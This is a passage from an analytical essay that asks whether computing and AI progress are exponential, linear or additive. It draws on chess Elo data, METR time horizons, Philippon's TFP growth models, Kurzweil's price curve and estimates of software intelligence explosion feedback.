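Thompson and his co-authors conclude that in most of these fields computing mattered at least as much as everything else combined. Chess programs used about 38% more computing each year. According to the fitted line, this accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points they gained annually. But algorithms were improving over the same years, so the estimate for computing includes some of their effect. The paper cites a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer, while IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him a few years later.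 This is hard to reconcile with attributing only 12% of the improvement to everything except computing.

The paper's defence is that engineers in these fields know from experiments that computing helps. American weather forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to test whether a faster computer would be worth buying. Such tests show that computing causes improvement, though not how much of the historical improvement it caused. When planning their hardware, Deep Blue's designers estimated a gain of about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, which suggests that the figure of 242 is at most modestly too high.

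There is less evidence for the other fields. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five had usable figures for computing. The oil estimate is based only on BP, because the researchers dropped three other companies for lack of reliable data. They estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have raised the rate by almost 230 points. The estimate makes sense only because the statistical model also assumes that drilling got harder, lowering the success rate by 14 points each year.

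The straight line for weather can't continue indefinitely either. The three-day error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, and on that line nine more tenfold increases in computing power would reduce it to about zero. A curve on which the error falls by roughly 7% with each tenfold increase never reaches zero. Over the fall from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees, the curve never differs from the line by much more than 0.2 degrees, which is close to the usual scatter of the data, so the record is only weak evidence for the line over the curve.

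### What a chess rating measures

Economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs, in which ten times the input multiplies output by a fixed factor. Thompson and colleagues present their results as an exception, because exponentially more computing brought only linear gains. In chess, the gains look linear because Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by a fixed factor.

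Elo ratings measure odds on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one if a draw counts as half a win. A program that gains 242 points therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about 4. The next table starts with a program equal to its opponent and uses the fitted line to show the effect of more computing.

| Computing | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
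|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially and the expected score levels off. Measured in odds, chess strength follows a power law, growing as computing to the power 0.6, so doubling the computing raises the odds by about half.

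Which column matters depends on whether the program is meant to beat people or other programs. In 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has achieved, which means odds of about 46 to 1 in its favor. More computing power now barely helps a program beat people, though it helps as much as ever against other programs.

### Error rates, loss and index scores

The same choice arises with speech recognition, Kurzweil's other example. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing halves the share of words a program gets wrong, from 16% to 8% and then 4%. Accuracy rises from 84% to 92% and then 96%, which looks like diminishing returns. But the average number of words per mistake doubles each time, from about 6 to 12.5 and then 25. A typist who corrects every mistake would notice the doubling more than the accuracy score.

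Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so scores must level off near 100% even if the underlying ability keeps rising. A gain from 98% to 99% adds only one point but halves the errors.

AI developers rely on scaling curves that show how a model's loss in predicting text falls as computation grows. The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to Transformers in 2025 implies that ten times the computation cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 19%. Halving it would take about 1,700 times the computation. These returns seem poor partly because loss is logarithmic. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the total loss falls from 2.9 to 2.71, the typical probability of the right word rises from about 5.5% to 6.7%, and the probability of a 100-word passage rises more than a hundred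 million-fold. Neither increase measures which new tasks the model can do.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. On this scale, as with Elo, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a given question by a fixed factor. Epoch AI finds that training computation grows fivefold a year and the index rises 14 points a year, which works out to about 20 points for each tenfold increase in computation. This is only a rough modern counterpart to the chess figure, because better algorithms and training methods also contributed to the 14 points.

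Kurzweil's V is computing per dollar, which has grown much more slowly than the total computation used in training. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 49% a year for AI chips. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost six years, compared with about 17 months for training computation. Developers made up most of the difference by using more hardware and running it for longer. If they stopped increasing hardware and training time, capability would improve much more slowly, even if its relation to computation stayed the same.

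An index also depends on which tests go into it. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

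### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI capability in human working time rather than abstract points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve to its success rate and finds the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. This length, called the system's time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

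METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 196 days over the whole record, but every 131 days since 2023. The latest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a larger set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

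A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, had already estimated that pace, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computation. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Training computation has grown fivefold a year, while task length has recently grown tenfold a year. Measured by task length, capability rises faster than computation, the opposite of what Kurzweil conceded. But the same progress is linear on Epoch AI's index, where one year's gain of 14 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in task length.

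A reanalysis of METR's data supports this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the abilities of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks, using a scale like Elo's. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. So as task length grew exponentially, ability grew roughly linearly, and the data alone can't show which better describes progress.

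Both could be true if a task is like a chain of steps, each of which can fail. If every step has a 1% chance of failing, an AI system has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the failure rate doubles that to 138. If the failure rate kept falling by the same proportion each year, the length of task the system could complete would grow exponentially. Real tasks don't quite fit this model. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. If steps failed at random, it would succeed on some attempts and fail on others at most tasks of this length.

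### Is a task that takes ten times as long ten times as hard?

The newsletter Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about three hours, so one could call GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder". This assumes that difficulty is proportional to time, which METR doesn't claim. In METR's view, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

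Equal ratios of task length don't always represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but warn that the relation between length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, the range of METR's newest measurements.

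The choice of tasks affects the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to other machine-learning tasks, puts the same model at about 38 hours but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, not far from METR's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their recorded times suggest.

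Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates of task length are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark. Some of the gap may also arise because his METR-based estimates were converted from Epoch AI's index.

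A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, and forecasters could correct for it. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If the gap keeps widening, the exponential trend holds only for tasks with checkable answers. But four months is barely more than one doubling time at METR's pace, too short to establish a different trend.

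METR's own results also differ by kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model where a program can check its answers, but this is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

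### Capability as a step towards research

In Kurzweil's argument, capability matters because it speeds up research, so the scale used to measure capability is unimportant if we relate computing power directly to the speed of research. Suppose capability is the logarithm of computing power. If the speed of research is proportional to capability, a tenfold increase in computing adds a fixed amount to that speed, and feedback is weak. If each point of capability multiplies the speed of research by a fixed factor, a tenfold increase in computing also multiplies that speed by a fixed factor, and feedback could be strong. A linear rise in capability is therefore compatible with both weak and strong feedback.

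Some recent evidence supports the stronger relation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from METR's study of AI research at Anthropic that a moderate rise in Epoch AI's index led to a large increase in the quality-adjusted research labour that AI supplies. He adds that more labour may not speed up research proportionally, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

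## What productivity and price trends show

If ideas arrive at a steady rate and each multiplies what came before, productivity should rise by a larger amount each year. If each idea instead adds about as much as the last, productivity should rise by the same amount every year, and its percentage growth rate should fall. Economists have looked for both patterns in more than a century of national data. Kurzweil bases his case on a similarly long record of computing prices.

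### How economists measure productivity

The usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP). Economists often assume that a country's output follows the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours worked, and α is a constant of about 0.3. A is TFP. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists measure everything else and attribute the remainder to A.

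Suppose capital and hours both rise by 10% and output rises by 12%. The formula attributes a 10% rise in output to the extra capital and labour, so TFP has risen by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.8%. New technology might explain the rise in TFP, but so might better schooling, better management or a mistake in measuring capital.

Growth theory has mostly assumed since the 1950s that TFP grows exponentially, so that each year's increase is proportional to the current level. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) compares this with an additive model, in which the yearly increase is constant. He finds that American TFP, set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. The table compares that straight line with an exponential that starts at the same rate.

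| Year | Additive TFP | Growth rate | Exponential TFP | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 1967 | 1.49 | 1.6% | 1.62 | 2.5% |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 1.2% | 2.63 | 2.5% |
| 2007 | 2.47 | 1.0% | 4.27 | 2.5% |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 5.71 | 2.5% |

Incomes still grow when TFP growth is additive. Higher TFP makes it worthwhile for businesses to invest in more capital, which raises output further. With α at 0.3, doubling TFP eventually raises output per hour about 2.7-fold. Living standards therefore rise by a larger amount each year, although their percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

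### Two forecasters in 1983

Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983. George believes in exponential growth and Daniela in additive growth. Each fits a curve to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extends it to 2019. Both curves fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, but Daniela's forecast stays close to the actual figures after that, while George's ends up much too high. George therefore has to explain a productivity slowdown that Daniela doesn't see.

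A good fit to past data is weak evidence for either model. If growth starts at 2% a year, their predictions differ by only about 2% after ten years, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Philippon therefore judges the models by forecasts at least ten years ahead.

He used TFP estimates for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. For each year he estimated the recent trend from earlier data only, then forecast TFP ten years later under each model. For the United States, the typical error was 8.6% of average TFP with the additive model and 10.7% with the exponential one. For forecasts twenty years ahead, the errors were 14.5% and 20.9%. The additive model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger on average.

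The results for these 23 countries are not fully independent, because many of the countries were catching up with the United States for part of the period, and growth usually slows as a country runs out of foreign technology to copy. Taiwan's TFP, for example, has followed a nearly straight line since the 1950s, but this is better evidence of how fast a country can adopt existing ideas than of whether new ideas multiply.

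### Breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line doesn't fit American TFP over the long run. With the 1890 level set to 1, TFP rose by about 0.017 a year until the early 1930s and by about 0.057 a year afterwards. Philippon attributes the change to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which took decades to spread through the economy.

For earlier centuries he uses British data. Good figures for working hours don't go back that far, so he estimates TFP from output per person, using assumptions he calls "heroic". He finds almost no TFP growth before about 1650 and two breaks after that.

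| New era | Country | Yearly increase in TFP (1890 = 1) | Increase as a share of TFP at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| from about 1650 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| from about 1830 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| from about 1930 | United States | 0.057 | 3.26% |

The break around 1650 is the hardest to explain, because it came a century before the Industrial Revolution. People may have started to work longer hours as rural cottage industry spread, which would appear in the estimate as higher productivity.

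Philippon combines these eras in a hybrid model. Each year, a new era has a 0.5% to 1% chance of beginning, and its yearly increase is proportional to TFP at that time. Growth is then additive within an era but multiplicative from one era to the next. If every era lasted 100 years and began with a yearly increase of 1.5%, TFP would multiply by 2.5 in each era, which is exponential growth averaging 0.9% a year.

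So even if the additive model is right about the past 90 years, growth could still be exponential over several centuries. The last column of the table suggests that it has been faster than exponential, since the starting rate rose more than ninefold between the first era and the third. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds the evidence for the twentieth century compelling but objects that the model leaves open the most interesting question, which is how often breaks occur and how large they are. A constant yearly chance of a break doesn't explain why the breaks have become larger. The essay also asks why computers haven't caused a break and whether they still might, since electricity took decades to show up in the figures.

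### The Bayesian comparison

*Is Growth Additive?*, a later paper by Callum Jones (not the Jones of the recipe model), López-Salido and Philippon (2026), tests the models more formally. It starts with a 90% probability that the exponential model is right and updates this as the data come in. In each year from 1890, both models assign probabilities to possible values of American TFP ten years later, and the model that assigned a higher probability to the actual value gains weight. Both models allow their trend to drift, so the exponential model isn't limited to one growth rate for the whole period.

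The additive model's weight stayed near its starting value of 10% until the 1970s, then rose to almost 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Before the First World War, growth was too slow for the additive and exponential curves to differ much, and the jump in the 1930s looked like the acceleration an exponential predicts. Robert Solow, who founded modern growth accounting in 1957, had data only for 1909 to 1949. Data from those years barely distinguish the two models, so his choice of an exponential was reasonable at the time.

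The final weight of almost 100% overstates the certainty of the result. Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, so Jones and colleagues divide the logarithm of the evidence by four. Data that favour one model by 20 to 1 then count as about 2 to 1. Even so, ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine years, so the test counts much of the evidence repeatedly. A lead just large enough to raise the additive model from 10% to 99% when they divide by four would raise it to only about 63% if they divided by ten.

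The additive model's ten-year forecasts also had a lower average squared error, at 0.068 compared with 0.158 for the exponential model.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists since 1992 how fast output per hour will grow over the next ten years. Their answers, converted to TFP, fit the additive model much better than the exponential one. The additive model also predicted actual TFP better than the economists did, especially between 2010 and 2020. Forecasts from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers also fit the additive model, except for those from 2017 to 2021, which were too optimistic.

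This is weaker evidence for additive growth than for slow growth. Each survey answer is a single average rate for ten years, so it can't show whether the forecaster expects additive or exponential growth. A forecaster who still expected exponential growth, but at a lower rate than before, would give much the same answer.

In the international data, which now cover 1950 to 2022, the additive model performs better in nearly every country. The paper names Ireland as the exception, but in its table of forecast errors the exception is Greece. The additive model also performs better for South Korea and Taiwan, while China's record is ambiguous because its growth accelerated around 1980. In the version published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research, Jones and colleagues describe American growth as "conditionally additive", a narrower claim than Philippon's in 2022.

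### How much depends on the fluctuations

In *report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic calculated that the data on American TFP since 1954 were about 50 times as probable under the additive model as under the other model. Philippon's 2022 paper doesn't report this likelihood ratio.

Most of that advantage came from the models' assumptions about yearly fluctuations rather than from the trend. The usual exponential model assumes that these fluctuations are a constant percentage of TFP, so they should get larger in absolute terms as TFP rises, but their absolute size hardly changed. When the critic let the fluctuations in both models grow or shrink over time, the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would then think the additive model 61% likely, which is too weak a result to refute exponential growth.

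The critic also objects that the additive model with three breaks has eleven adjustable numbers, while a plain exponential has two, so the additive model would fit better even if growth were exponential. When the critic gave both models the same number of breaks and fitted them to the long British record, the data favoured the exponential by a factor of 3,742. The critic doesn't trust a figure that large, which may reflect a programming error or a failed search for the best fit. Even so, the critic concludes that the long record doesn't seem to support the additive model.

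Jones and colleagues don't mention the post, but some of their checks address its objections. In one, they let the size of the fluctuations change up to three times in each model. In another, they let the trend change twice in both models, and then gave the exponential model one more change than the additive one. The additive model got a weight close to 100% in all these tests. Comparing squared errors also avoids much of the problem, because the result doesn't depend on the size of the fluctuations each model predicts.

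In a revised version of his paper, Philippon (2023) had already tested how often chance alone would produce his result, by simulating 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth really was exponential. The additive model made better forecasts in about a quarter of them. Its advantage was as large as in the real data in only about 2% of all the histories, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

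The two sides reach different conclusions partly because they use different tests. The critic's ratio for the United States comes from year-to-year changes since 1954, which are weak evidence about curvature. Jones and colleagues use ten-year forecasts over a much longer period, which are better evidence, although the forecasts overlap. American TFP since the war looks closer to a straight line than to an exponential with a constant rate. But many curves lie between the two, such as one that rises with the square of time, and Jones and colleagues accept that they can't reject models with weaker curvature than an exponential.

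### From TFP to ideas

Philippon concludes that new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it". His data don't establish this, because productivity could also rise in a straight line if new ideas multiplied knowledge but arrived less often.

Suppose every idea raises TFP by 1%. It takes about 70 ideas to raise TFP from 1 to 2, but only about 41 to raise it from 2 to 3. If an economy has 70 ideas in one 40-year period and 41 in the next, TFP rises by 1 in both periods. TFP would also rise equally in both periods if each idea added a fixed amount and the number of ideas per period stayed constant. TFP data alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

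The growth of research makes the additive reading harder to defend. Bloom's group estimates that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If each researcher produced ideas at a constant rate and each idea added the same amount, the yearly increase in TFP should have grown 23-fold too. Philippon acknowledges that his model doesn't explain why it hasn't. One explanation he mentions is that knowledge grows exponentially along with the number of researchers, but TFP grows only with the logarithm of knowledge, so each new idea would add less to TFP than the one before.

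Philippon also gives an argument that doesn't depend on curve fitting. He estimates that if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, the exponential model would put American TFP 58% higher today and output per hour twice as high. The additive model would put TFP 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher, which he finds much more believable. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that every improvement raises all later productivity by the same percentage. But his hybrid model has a milder version of the same property. If TFP were 10% higher at the start of the next era, every increase in that era would also be 10% larger.

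The measure is also too broad to test Kurzweil's claim about computers. An industry contributes to national TFP growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. If chip-making were 1% of the economy and its productivity grew by 40% a year, it would add 0.4 percentage points. If cheaper chips then reduced its share to 0.5%, it would add only 0.2 points, even if its productivity still grew by 40% a year. We therefore can't tell from national TFP whether a new transistor design and a better processor layout multiply each other's effects.

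Whether TFP grows in a straight line depends on how economists define it. Philippon's result holds when TFP includes the effect of better education. In data that count education as part of labour instead, the yearly increases shrink somewhat. They become constant again under an equally standard formula in which technology multiplies only labour.

Philippon argues that growth is exponential only if discoveries help produce more discoveries of the same kind. A better microscope might lead to new drugs, but that is a one-time benefit unless the drugs lead to better microscopes. He considers Moore's law a possible example but judges it "probably better than linear but worse than exponential". Keeping up the pace took many more researchers, though each added far more transistors than before. He finds it hard to imagine any examples outside computer manufacturing.

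### Kurzweil's curve for computing

For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 American census to the personal computers of his day. He measured how many calculations per second each provided for $1,000, after adjusting for inflation. On a logarithmic scale the points curved upwards, so he fitted a double exponential:

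calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table shows what the formula implies.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Using this estimate, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing capacity around 2023.

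How close he came depends on what counts as a calculation. Computers can store numbers with more or fewer binary digits, or bits, and calculations on shorter numbers are less precise but faster. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card widely used for AI, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599. The next table uses Nvidia's figures for the card's maximum speed.

| Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ |
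|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 190 times |
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 48 times |
| 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 24 times |
| 4-bit | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 12 times |

Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would reduce each shortfall by roughly 40%. But the card has to be installed in a computer, and programs rarely reach its maximum speed.

Kurzweil also said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is therefore with the card's 8-bit or 4-bit speed, which makes his forecast too high by a factor of roughly 10 to 25. Dividing his forecast by 100 instead gives a figure for ordinary calculations, and the card's 32-bit speed is about half that figure. It isn't clear how he allowed for this difference, because the same formula also fits twentieth-century machines that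 did ordinary calculations.

His formula reaches the card's 8-bit speed in 2018 and its 32-bit speed in 2015, so the hardware arrived about four to seven years later than forecast. This error is small for a 22-year forecast of a quantity that grew more than 10,000-fold.

Performance per dollar grew more slowly than the double exponential predicted. Starting from the formula's value for 2000, it doubled every 19 months on average when measured by the card's 32-bit speed, and every 16 months when measured by its 8-bit speed. The formula gives a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, and shorter ones after that. Growth remained exponential and rapid, but it didn't speed up as predicted. Part of it came from switching to less precise arithmetic, which can't continue much below 4 bits.

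### Disputes about the record

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that the common versions of Moore's law didn't match the data. He said people had stretched the law from the number of components on a chip to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development.

Modis (2012) recounts in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that versions of Moore's law have given the doubling time as one year, 18 months and two years. Over long periods, these rates lead to vastly different results. If the number of transistors on the average microprocessor had doubled every 18 months from 1971, it would have reached about 25 trillion by 2021, over 400 times the actual figure.

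But growth is still exponential if the doubling time is two years instead of 18 months, and Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on transistor counts. In his 2001 essay he called Moore's law the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expected it to end by 2019. He preferred to measure calculations per second per dollar because this includes improvements at every level of the machine.

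That answers the complaint about definitions, but his record has weaknesses too. He chose famous machines, which were often famous because they were unusually advanced, and his 49 machines cover a century, with long gaps in the early decades.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, accepts that computing grew exponentially but denies that this tells us much about the future. He thinks all natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. The simplest such curve is

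X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway there, and a sets how steep the curve is. Growth is proportional both to what has already happened and to what remains. Early on nearly everything remains, so the curve is almost exactly exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1% higher. It is 15% higher when growth reaches 13% of the ceiling, and twice as high at the halfway point.

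Modis infers that an exponential trend probably has less than a factor of 14 left to grow once people can see it seriously affecting society. For transistors, he allowed at most a factor of eight after 2012. Intel's largest processor that year, the Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling would be about 25 billion. But by 2021 the average microprocessor had 58 billion.

Modis's example of American oil shows why such ceilings are hard to predict. Total production followed an exponential from 1859 to about 1951 and an S-curve afterwards, as he describes. But drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and yearly production more than doubled between 2008 and 2023. Kurzweil argues that computing advances in the same way, with a new technology starting a new S-curve whenever the old one levels off. Modis replies that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which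 must level off too. That is probably true in a finite world, but an S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exponential, so past data can't show when it will level off.

Modis also found that an S-curve fits American output about three times as well as an exponential does, by a standard measure of error. The additive model, which has no ceiling, could also explain why growth has fallen below an exponential, so this slowdown doesn't show that growth will stop.

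### Why an exponential trend doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose computing per dollar has doubled about every two years for a long time. Each of the four explanations in the next table would produce exactly that curve.

| Explanation | What would double performance every two years | If spending and production stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas multiply | 1.9 ideas a year, each worth 20%, from a constant research effort | performance keeps doubling |
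| Investment grows | performance is proportional to total research spending so far, which doubles every two years | growth becomes linear |
| Production grows | performance rises 25% each time total production doubles, which happens every eight months | growth slows to roughly the cube root of time |
| Computers speed up research | performance is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to performance | performance keeps doubling |

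The first row is Moravec's baseline case, and the last is the simplest case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Both predict the same prices for every year, so more price data won't distinguish between them.

The explanation based on production relies on the common finding that costs fall by about a fifth each time an industry's total output doubles. If output grows exponentially, costs fall exponentially too, even though engineers learn less from each additional chip than from the one before. Lower prices may also increase production, since people buy more chips when chips get cheaper. As long as prices and production both change at steady rates, researchers can't tell from price and production records alone how much each affects the other.

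Companies may also have treated the trend as a target. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who suggested that Moore's law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replies that computing was getting exponentially cheaper decades before chips existed, so the goal can't explain the whole record. This is a good reply for the early period, but it doesn't show that the whole trend had one cause. Early calculators might have improved because inventors found better mechanisms, and later chips because companies spent far more on research each year.

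Identifying the cause requires tracking research effort, production and the number of innovations as well as prices. For chips, the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers rules out the simplest version of Moravec's case, but not the idea that innovations multiply. The most useful evidence would come from a period when one of these quantities changed sharply and the others didn't, such as a long freeze in research spending while factories kept expanding. The chip industry has had few such periods, because its sales, research budgets and performance have mostly grown together.

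## What happens when AI does the research

Kurzweil assumed that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their performance, and we can't tell from price records whether he was right. Forecasters who study AI now use a more general equation for this feedback and try to measure its exponents. They mostly apply it to software, because an AI company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software, without extra hardware or human researchers.

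### The feedback equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given amount of computation. Let R be research input, such as the number of researchers. The equation is

dS/dt = a × S^φ × R^λ

where a is a constant. Jones, who later built the recipe model, used this form for whole economies in 1995.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes the gain from adding researchers. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. This can happen because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers improves software by a constant percentage each year. If φ is lower, each further gain of the same percentage takes more research.

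Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and

dS/dt ∝ S^(φ+λ)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to S^(φ+λ−1). Whether it rises or falls depends on

r = λ/(1 − φ)

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and is exponential if r is exactly 1.

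The table compares exponential growth with two cases where λ is 0.6. The first doubling takes six months in each. If φ is 0.2, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If φ is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before.

| Doublings of S | Years if r = 0.75 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
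| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 5.6 |
| infinitely many | never | never | 7.5 |

With an r of 1.2, a singularity occurs after 7.5 years, while with an r of 0.75, software efficiency grows roughly as the fifth power of time. Yet the two cases reach five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, only 14 months apart.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would at first speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. If r is 0.75, an eightfold speed-up would fade away only after 15 doublings. If software had been doubling every three months before, those 15 doublings would take about 18 months instead of 45.

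### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the equation holds only if software efficiency grows r times as fast as research input. So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but only the range for language models was entirely above 1. The range for reinforcement learning was 0.38 to 2.71.

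They regard papers as a poor measure. Research in one field often helps another, as when language model developers borrowed a technique called residual connections from computer vision. If the outside research that helped language models grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true r is higher than their estimate. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

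Davidson and Houlden took an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision and adjusted it for a future in which AI does the research on fixed hardware.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
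| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, which makes new algorithms useful | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly cancel, so whether r ends up above 1 depends heavily on judgement. For example, the first adjustment doubles r, as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The final r would be about 1.0 with the lower factor and 1.5 with the higher one. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives roughly a 60% chance that it is above 1.

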